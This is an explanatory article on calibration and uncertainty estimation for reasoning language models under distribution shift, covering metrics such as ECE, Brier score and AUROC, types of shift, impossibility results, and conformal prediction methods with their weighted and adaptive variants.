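# Uncertainty estimation under distribution shift for language models that reason before answering

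## What calibration, distribution shift and written reasoning mean

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means estimating how likely a model's output is to be correct and attaching that number to the output. For example, a clinic that uses a language model to sort referral letters might let software act on answers rated 98% likely to be correct and send those rated 60% to a doctor. This works only if the ratings match how often the answers are correct, and they tend to match worst on inputs unlike those the developers used to build and check the system. Statisticians call this difference in inputs distribution shift. When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning provides more evidence for judging the answer, but it also gives an early mistake more chance to lead to a confident conclusion.

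### From question to trace to answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. A reasoning model works the same way, but its developers have trained it to write a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before the final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the standard examples, and finds no obvious difference in structure between such models and ordinary chat models. They differ in their training, which usually includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces several responses to a problem with a known solution, a checker marks the final answers, and an update to the parameters makes the successful responses more likely. *Native Reasoning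 Models* (2026) describes this objective as reinforcing any trace that ends in a correct answer. The objective does not reward well-placed doubt, so it is a possible cause of these models' overconfidence.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, write the response to a prompt $x$ as $y=(r,a)$, where $r$ is the reasoning trace and $a$ is the answer. $Z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence estimate $C$ is a number between 0 and 1 that should track $Z$.

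It matters when in the process someone asks for the number. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, separate two quantities:

$$P(Z=1\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Z=1\mid x,r,a).$$

The first quantity is the chance that the model will solve the problem, before it has written anything. The second is the chance that the answer it reached through a specific trace is correct. Because generation is random, the two can differ a lot. If six out of ten sampled responses to a problem are right, the first quantity is about 0.6 for all ten, while a good estimate of the second would be high for the six correct responses and low for the other four.

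Neither is the same as $p_\theta(a\mid x,r)$, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer given the trace. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) shows a model that reads images and text measuring an object as 3 inches when it was 2. The probability of "3" rose as the trace converged on that answer. This probability partly measures how well the answer follows from the trace, so it can be high even when both are wrong.

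A confidence of 0.7 is also hard to interpret for a single question. Canberra either is the capital of Australia or it isn't. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that once the question and answer are fixed, the "probability" of correctness may simply be 0 or 1. The usual solution is to evaluate confidence scores over many questions.

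### How to score a confidence estimate

Calibration is the bulk requirement. Among 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right; that is the illustration in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and the formal version is

$$P(Z=1\mid C=c)=c\quad\text{for every } c.$$

Nobody can check this exactly with finite data, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many of the $n$ answers fall in each bin $B_m$:

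$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Zollo and colleagues use 12 bins that each hold the same number of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are only loosely comparable.

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each prediction:

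$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC asks something else, namely whether right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $C^+$ and $C^-$; then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(C^+>C^-)+\tfrac12P(C^+=C^-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so applying a strictly increasing function to all of them leaves it unchanged, no matter how good or bad the new values are as probabilities.

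Selective prediction depends on how $C$ ranks the answers. The system answers only if $C\ge\tau$ for some threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains. Raising $\tau$ trades coverage, $P(C\ge\tau)$, against risk, the error rate $P(Z=0\mid C\ge\tau)$ among the answers given.

A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer has an ECE of zero. But its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. With a threshold of 0.7 or below, the system answers everything and gets 30% wrong, and with any higher threshold it answers nothing. Its AUROC is 0.5. Finlay and colleagues say ECE should never be reported alone for this reason. The Brier score partly reflects this problem because it is the sum of a squared calibration error and the variance in correctness among answers with the same confidence. This model scores 0 on the first term and $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ on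 the second.

Zollo and colleagues compared confidence methods across 36 pairings of reasoning model and dataset. Recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.069, better than the 0.090 for self-consistency, which is the rate at which repeated samples (here 100) agree on an answer. But anyone who chose the recalibrated probabilities for their lower ECE would have picked a method that was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.836 for self-consistency.

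### Three ways the data can change

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular population of inputs, so a model that is calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. What can be recovered after a shift depends on which part of the population changed.

The joint distribution of inputs and correct answers is $p(x,y)$. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a tax assistant's developers might check it on questions from salaried employees before self-employed people with foreign income start to use it. Every question has the same correct answer as before, but hard questions are now more common. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a move into another language or specialised jargon as the severe form of covariate shift for language models, where performance can drop abruptly.

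Label shift, which is easy to confuse with this, is a change in the answer frequencies $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, a model might sort customer messages into complaints and everything else when a faulty product raises the share of complaints from 5% to 40%. Both kinds of message are still worded as before. If messages with a certain ambiguous wording used to be complaints half of the time, Bayes' rule implies that this wording was 19 times as likely to appear in a complaint as in any other message. At the new base rate, a message with the same wording is a complaint about 93% of the time, so a model that still outputs 0.5 is badly underconfident.

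The correct answer to a question can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, a word that used to signal a negative review might become slang for something good, or a parliament might raise a tax threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new laws and new software interfaces among the shifts that language models encounter. Concept shift is the hardest of the three for confidence estimation because the question looks the same as it did before the answer changed.

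In theory, a well-known remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which gives each old example the weight $w(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and refits the confidence scale on the weighted data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on language models that score other models' answers. In an artificial covariate shift, built so that weighting should matter, it cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. In an artificial shift of the correct labels, no reweighting helped, and the score stayed at about 0.31. On transfers between real datasets, such as from grade-school mathematics to reading comprehension, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. A simple classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart almost perfectly, so hardly any old examples resembled the new ones and deserved extra weight.

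### One number for two kinds of question

A small example shows how calibration can break while every correct answer stays the same. A model attaches 0.7 to its answers on two kinds of question. On kind A it is right 90% of the time and on kind B 50%. If users send the two kinds in equal numbers, accuracy is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.70$, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Then the mix moves to 10% kind A and 90% kind B. Accuracy falls to

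$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.5=0.54,$$

and the model still outputs 0.7.

This is pure covariate shift. For any given question the chance of a right answer is what it was. But calibration conditions on the score rather than on the question, and $P(Z=1\mid C=0.7)$ has dropped by 16 points because the score lumps together questions that the shift pulled apart. Compare a second model with the same answers that attaches 0.9 to kind A and 0.5 to kind B:

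| | 50/50 mix | 10/90 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models | 70% | 54% |
| ECE, always 0.7 | 0 | 0.16 |
| ECE, 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score, always 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Brier score, 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| AUROC, always 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The second model stays calibrated at any mix of A and B. Its AUROC still falls, because AUROC also depends on the population, and with most questions now of one kind there is less to separate. With fresh labels, someone could correct the first model's ECE by replacing 0.7 with 0.54, but it would still give both kinds of question the same confidence and would be miscalibrated again the next time the mix changed.

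Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use the term "grouping loss" for this hidden defect, in which samples with equal confidence have different true chances of being right. In the example, it is the difference between the Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.17, and it was present before any shift. They found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, notably under distribution shift. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found a substantial amount in large language models, where confidence behaved differently for questions about popular and obscure entities. Detommaso and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, so the two errors cancel on average. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within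 each of many overlapping groups of questions. This protects against a change in the proportions of those groups, but less against kinds of question outside them.

### Out of which distribution?

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as some reference set, and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. For a classifier with one training set, the reference set was usually that training set. A reasoning model has at least three candidates: the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which the model first learned; the post-training data, on which developers fine-tune it or apply reinforcement learning; and the calibration data, a much smaller set of examples used to fit the confidence scale.

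Authors differ in which of these they use. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tunes a model on one set of school science questions and treats three other question sets as shifted, so it defines shift relative to the fine-tuning data. Finlay and colleagues define it relative to the reinforcement-learning data. They train a model on mathematics and count the general-knowledge set TriviaQA as out-of-distribution. Zollo and colleagues mean a gap between calibration and test data. They fit the confidence scale on mathematics problems in some languages and test it on problems in others, regardless of the underlying models' pretraining data.

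A problem can be outside the distribution of a model's pretraining data but inside that of its post-training data, or the reverse. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to some of them on problems with 11 to 14. For those models, a 12-operation problem is outside the pretraining distribution and inside the post-training one. Trivia questions given to a model that has just been post-trained on mathematics are probably inside the pretraining distribution and outside the post-training one.

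Outsiders usually can't compare test questions with a commercial model's pretraining data, because they don't know what is in it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the possibility that the "new" test questions were in that data. Some researchers therefore build their own small models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) proposes a model trained only on clean machine-written children's stories, so that a spelling mistake really is new to it. Researchers then know what the model has seen, but the models they study are far smaller than the ones people use. When a paper reports that a confidence method still works out of distribution, the shift may be to a new language, a new subject or a new depth of reasoning, and success on one is weak evidence about the others.

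### How the problem took shape

Concern about confidence under shift predates reasoning models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed distributional change among the practical safety problems of machine learning. Their example was a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings, does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. They wanted a system that often performs well on the new distribution and also "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They called the covariate shift assumption very strong, and also untestable because testing it requires correct answers that are missing in deployment, and a system that relies on this assumption can fail without warning.

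A year later Guo and colleagues showed that the large neural networks of the day were poorly calibrated even without any shift, mostly through overconfidence, and that a one-parameter fix went a long way. A classifier computes a vector of raw scores $\mathbf z$, one per possible answer, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number $T$ first:

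$$\hat q=\max_k\,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf z/T)_k.$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities but doesn't change which answer scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting $T$ on held-out labelled examples takes a fraction of a second. The method lowered the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. Guo and colleagues note that it assumes the held-out and test examples come from the same distribution.

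Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They blurred and distorted photographs in 16 ways at five intensities, gave a newsgroup classifier posts on topics missing from its training, and scrambled the categories in advertising data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on unshifted and lightly shifted images, but its ECE rose sharply under heavier shift. On the advertising data, its Brier score was worse than with no correction.

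The ensemble held up best. It averaged the predictions of ten copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies tend to agree where the training data settle the answer and disagree where they don't, so the average becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Five copies gave most of the benefit. But even ensembles deteriorated under heavy shift, and few developers could afford to train a large language model five times just to estimate its errors. Sampling several responses from one model takes far less computation, but all the samples come from the same parameters and may share the same mistakes.

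Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections fitted after training helped newer image models under mild corruption but could worsen their calibration under severe shift. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, one model's ECE under heavy cloud was 0.403 with temperature scaling fitted on clear images and 0.400 without it. More encouragingly, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that classifiers built on broadly pretrained models stay better calibrated under shift whichever correction is applied, and attributes this to the pretraining rather than to size.

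Results for language models are somewhat more mixed. The main part of Afrin and Shihab's study transferred calibration methods between eight tasks, using eight small models. The models' raw confidences were so poorly calibrated (average ECE 0.393) that temperature scaling fitted on the wrong task still reduced the error to 0.281, which remains high. Platt scaling, which has two parameters, made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in only 9%. With 40 questions per task, the individual transfers are noisy, but the averages suggest that a few labelled examples from the new task help more than a more flexible method fitted on the old one.

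Often there is no such evidence. Afrin and Shihab also prove that without it, old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs can't guarantee an accurate confidence estimate. Suppose that all the new inputs look alike, and that the model answers them correctly either a quarter or three quarters of the time. The available data are identical in both cases, so any procedure must give the same estimate in both, and in one of them it will be off by at least 0.25. A method that does better may rely on an assumption about what the shift leaves unchanged, as in conformal prediction, which builds sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate. It may also use information already in the model, which repeated samples, internal states or the written trace might reveal. Researchers disagree about which of these to trust when the input is new.

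## The case for statistical guarantees from outside the model

Advocates of statistical guarantees distrust a model's own confidence because the same network also produces the answer, so whatever leads to a wrong answer on an unfamiliar input may distort the confidence too. They prefer to treat the model as a black box and wrap it in a procedure with a proven guarantee. The proof relies on an assumption about how the new data relate to a set of labelled examples. Anyone deploying the system can read that assumption and ask whether it holds, which they can't do when a model only writes "I am 90% sure".

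### Why every method needs an assumption

Afrin and Shihab's proof about inputs that look alike is one case of a more general argument. Suppose a model correctly answers a fraction $a$ of a batch of new yes-or-no questions. In a second possible world, the available data are the same but the correct answer to every question is the opposite, so the model's accuracy is $1-a$. Any estimate of accuracy is therefore off by at least $|a-\tfrac12|$ in at least one of the two worlds. If $a$ is 0.9, that is an error of at least 0.4.

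Ruling out the second world requires an assumption about the shift, even though nobody expects the answers to arithmetic questions to flip. The argument shows only that some such assumption is necessary.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a broader version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know the old distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the new distribution of inputs $p_t(x)$ perfectly, which is more than we could learn from any finite dataset. We can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data if and only if our assumptions allow only one $p_t(y\mid x)$, the rule that links new inputs to correct answers. So estimating a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

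Ordinary shifts can cause the same trouble without any reversed answers. In the earlier example, a company's complaints rose from 5% to 40% of messages, which raised the chance that a message with an ambiguous wording was a complaint from 50% to 93%. The company sees only unlabelled messages, in which that wording has become about four times as common. Covariate shift could produce the same inbox if more customers happened to write that way and half of those messages were still complaints. A correction for label shift gives 93%, one for covariate shift gives 50%, and the company can't tell from the messages alone which is right. Garg and colleagues give a formal example of this kind and conclude that no single method works for every type of shift.

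A method for predicting accuracy can still work well on many real shifts. Garg and colleagues propose one that picks a confidence threshold on old data so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. The predicted accuracy on new data is then the share of new examples above the same threshold. Across image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They add that any such method, including theirs, must fail on some shifts, and a user doesn't know beforehand whether the next shift is one of them.

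Covariate shift, the popular assumption that $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same when the inputs change, is too weak on its own to guarantee success on a new distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner with labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. Success isn't guaranteed unless the inputs from the two distributions are also similar and some classifier available to the learner does well on both distributions. The paper also constructs pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting the old examples helps a lot on one task and does great damage on the other.

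A more modest goal is to notice when an input is new and abstain. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings where the test data may include classes absent from training, no algorithm can learn to do this, but it also finds that the conditions of its theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of these negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learning. Roughly, the new definition lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all. This is encouraging in principle, but someone with a fixed dataset still may not know whether it is large enough.

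### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) traces conformal prediction to work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and $n$ labelled calibration examples that were not used in training. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct answer, and the user chooses the target coverage, $1-\alpha$.

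The procedure needs a nonconformity score $S(x,y)$, which is larger the worse an answer $y$ fits the question $x$. For multiple-choice questions a common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to $y$. Write $S_1,\dots,S_n$ for the scores of the correct answers to the calibration questions. The threshold $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of them, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

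and $q$ is infinite if $k$ exceeds $n$. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores at most $q$.

The proof is short. Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the correct answer to the new question, which nobody knows yet. The set contains that answer exactly when $S_{n+1}\le q$, which happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. Now suppose that someone lists the $n+1$ scores without revealing which one belongs to the new question. If the examples are exchangeable, each score is equally likely to be the new one:

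$$P(S_{n+1}=v_i)=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If there are no ties, the coverage is therefore $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ and less than $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. The proof uses exchangeability only to show that the coverage equals $k/(n+1)$. It does not depend on the quality of the model or the score, and a poor model just produces larger sets.

For example, with nine calibration scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a target of 80%, $k=\lceil 10\times0.8\rceil=8$ and the threshold is 0.8. On a new question with four options, the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, so the options score 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The set contains the first two.

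The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) report that with 500 calibration examples and a 90% target, the error rate has a 48% chance of exceeding 10%. A stricter guarantee would keep the error rate at or below 10% for at least nine calibration sets in ten. A formula they quote from earlier work by Duchi implies that the threshold must then miss at most about 6.4% of the 500 calibration answers. Their method keeps the guarantee valid as the calibration set grows, and it covers losses other than missing the correct answer. It also extends to distribution shift, but only if the user knows exactly how much more or less likely each example has become. Related methods use this kind of risk control to decide when a reasoning model can stop writing.

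### Reweighting the calibration examples

Under covariate shift the equation in the proof is wrong. If someone lists all $n+1$ examples without saying which is new, the new one is more likely to be an input that is typical of the new distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues showed that its probability of being example $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{n+1})},\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

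The weight $w$ is the density ratio used in importance weighting. Weighted conformal prediction replaces $\frac{1}{n+1}$ with $p_i$ and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. It puts mass $p_i$ on each calibration score and the new question's mass at infinity, because that question's score is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative mass reaches $1-\alpha$.

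With the same nine scores and the same 80% target, the weights change the result as follows:

| Weights | Mass up to 0.8 | Mass up to 0.9 | Threshold | Options in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on everything | 8/10 = 0.80 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.8 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 on the top three scores and on the new question | 12/18 = 0.67 | 15/18 = 0.83 | 0.9 | 3 of 4 |
| The same, but 10 on the new question | 12/25 = 0.48 | 15/25 = 0.60 | infinite | 4 of 4 |

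In the second row, the new inputs resemble the calibration questions on which the model did worst, so the threshold rises. In the third row, the new question is so unlike the calibration data that its own share of the weight, 40%, exceeds the 20% error allowance. The set then contains every answer, so it is certain to include the right one but gives the user no information.

In practice, users must estimate the density ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled new inputs. If $\hat p(x)$ is the classifier's estimated probability that $x$ is new, the odds $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ are proportional to the density ratio, and the constant cancels in the formula for $p_i$. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, a probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.91 gives about 10.

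Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, each described by five numbers. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% coverage target, ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without shift and 82.2% under an artificial covariate shift. Weighting raised the average under shift to 90.8% with the true density ratio and 91.0% with an estimated ratio.

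The weighted method's coverage varied more from split to split because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, commonly estimated as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. When three of the nine calibration scores have weight 3 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size is about 6.8.

Similar weighting handles label shift, an extension that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas. But the user still has to know which kind of shift has occurred, and that could not be determined from the unlabelled inbox.

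### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked what is left of the guarantee when nobody knows the type of shift or the density ratio. In their method the user fixes weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 in advance, giving more to the calibration examples that seem more relevant, while the new example has weight 1. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of examples and $Z^i$ the same sequence with the new example and the $i$-th one swapped. Then

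$$\text{loss of coverage}\ \le\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,d_{TV}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves their distribution unchanged, so the loss is zero for any weights. If the examples are independent, each distance in the formula is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new example.

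Suppose that half of a large calibration set is old, at a distance of 0.3 from the new data, and the other half is recent, at a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, coverage could fall by as much as 32 points, so a 90% target guarantees only 58% coverage. Lowering the weight of the old examples to 0.1 reduces the maximum loss to about 9 points. Barber and colleagues saw a similar benefit on Australian electricity data, where ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period and the weighted version stayed close to it.

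They also proved a sharper bound that depends only on how the scores shift. This matters for language models because questions can change a great deal in topic and style without the model's errors becoming more frequent or more severe, and coverage then still holds.

Still, nobody can compute the bound in deployment, since the distances depend on the correct answers to the new questions. Lowering the weights also tends to enlarge the prediction sets. Setting them all to zero reduces the loss to zero but makes every set contain every possible answer. And without further assumptions, a user can't know whether a given shift will push coverage above or below the target. Barber and colleagues argue that rough qualitative knowledge is often enough to choose sensible weights, for instance that recent data resemble tomorrow's data more than old data do. This is reasonable for electricity demand,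 but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for the next question someone types into a chatbot.

A simpler remedy is available if the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that compares the coverage achieved so far with the target and adjusts the next prediction set accordingly. However, it needs a steady supply of labels, which most deployments under shift lack.

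### Applying the weights to language models

An airfoil measurement has five numbers, while a prompt is a sequence of words of almost any length. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate a density ratio directly on text. Their method, DS-CP, works on a compressed version of the prompts:

1. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model under test, turns each calibration question and each unlabelled new question into a list of 384 numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
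2. A classifier learns to tell the new questions from the calibration questions using these lists.
3. The classifier's odds give an estimated density ratio $\hat w_i$ for each calibration question.
4. A fixed number $\lambda$ takes the place of the new question's own weight. By default it is the largest of the $\hat w_i$.
5. The weighted scores give a threshold, which applies to the whole batch of new questions.

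The fourth step, which Lin and colleagues call regularization, keeps the sets from becoming useless. Even with 384 numbers per question, a classifier may separate the new questions so easily that their weights far exceed all the others, as in the last row of the table above. In that row, DS-CP would reduce the weight from 10 to 3, which would bring the threshold back from infinity to 0.9.

But the infinite threshold correctly reflected how little information the calibration data contained about the new question. Capping the weight adds no such information, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. Lin and colleagues instead prove a bound like the one by Barber and colleagues, in which coverage can fall short by an unknown amount. The shortfall is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions. This is a substantial assumption, because embeddings group questions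 by meaning, and two questions about the same theorem can differ widely in difficulty.

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a version of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, with 17 subjects and six options per question. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, across all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. With standard conformal prediction, every model had pairs in which coverage fell well below the target, and for several models even the median pair was below it. DS-CP raised median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls rarer. Its prediction sets were generally larger, but only modestly.

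DS-CP improved coverage most where standard conformal prediction had fallen furthest short, and barely changed it where it was already adequate. This pattern suggests that DS-CP is not simply enlarging every set, which would also raise coverage. Smaller values of $\lambda$ left some pairs under-covered, while larger ones made the sets grow quickly with little gain in coverage. Results were similar with three different embedding models and three classifiers.

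The test mainly compared DS-CP with standard conformal prediction, so it is unclear how DS-CP compares with other methods designed for shift. DS-CP also needs a batch of new questions before it can answer the first one. The models tested, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, were fairly old, and the scores came from the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters, without a reasoning trace. Lin and colleagues also warn that a larger prediction set doesn't make the underlying model more reliable.

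### When the text is free or the model changes

Most answers from a reasoning model are free text, with too many possible answers to list. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, avoids the need to list them by deleting poorly supported claims from a response. A language model splits the response into short factual claims, and a scorer rates how well supported each one is. For each calibration response, the procedure finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. If a response has true claims rated 0.9 and 0.6 and a false one rated 0.7, the filter must remove everything rated 0.7 or less, including the true claim rated 0.6. The procedure then filters new responses using a high quantile of these thresholds. Under exchangeability, all the remaining claims are true with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

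Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the calibration claims come from a different model than the test responses. They filtered small open models' responses to requests for biographies, competition mathematics problems and search-engine questions, all supplied with a relevant reference text. They calibrated on either 50 examples from the same model as the test responses or 50 human-annotated examples generated by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of responses containing only true claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. With only 50 calibration examples, the achieved rate can vary by several points, but that applies to both conditions. Some scorers seemed robust to the change when Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, but they also discarded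 far more true claims, and the pattern was different with other models.

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test responses with convincing false ones. The more they replaced, the further factuality fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data raised factuality again, but the filter then left many more responses empty. An empty response contains no false claims, so the usual measure counts it as a success. A high factuality figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of responses that are not empty.

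Coverage can also fail when the questions and the trained model both stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only two runtime settings, temperature and quantization (storing the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory). They ran eight small models under 12 combinations of these settings, with a coverage target of 0.90. The table shows average coverage across the models with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5.

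| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

The four-option question from earlier shows how temperature can do this. Halving the temperature squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 become roughly 0.78, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.8, fitted at the old temperature, admits only options with a probability of at least 0.2, so the second option drops out of the set even though the model ranks the options as before. Raising the temperature can make the sets too large.

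Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting the damage. In a comparison that averaged over four inference temperatures, the worst choice of calibration settings left one model with a coverage of 0.22 on DBpedia-14 and another with 0.89. Calibrating separately under every combination of settings and using the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases, but it produced larger prediction sets. This method protects only against the settings included in calibration. Reasoning models probably have more settings to include, since a limit on the length of the trace could also change the scores. A company that uses a model through a provider's service may not know when the provider has changed something.

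### When the average hides a failing group

Critics of conformal prediction point out that coverage of 80% overall could mean 95% for one group of users and 65% for another. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) found gaps of about this size without any distribution shift. They had models write about eight kinds of subject, with 300 texts for each, and filtered all the claims with a single threshold. For Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, coverage was 15 points below the 80% target on texts about artworks and 8 points above it on texts about films.

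Their remedy is to adapt the threshold to the prompt. They split the calibration data in two. On the first part, they train a small network to predict, from an embedding of the prompt, how strict the filter needs to be. On the second part, they divide each score by that prediction and run ordinary conformal prediction on the results. The guarantee of average coverage holds however bad the network is, because the network is fixed before the second part is used. Its quality affects only how evenly coverage is spread across different kinds of prompt.

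| Gemma 3 12B, 80% target | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, adaptive | Claims removed, one threshold | Claims removed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| Films | 87.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 80.6% |

The average distance from the target across all eight categories fell from 6.45 points to 0.85. A separate threshold for each category did slightly better, at 0.50, but that requires knowing the category of every prompt. The adaptive method's coverage also varied more between random splits of the data.

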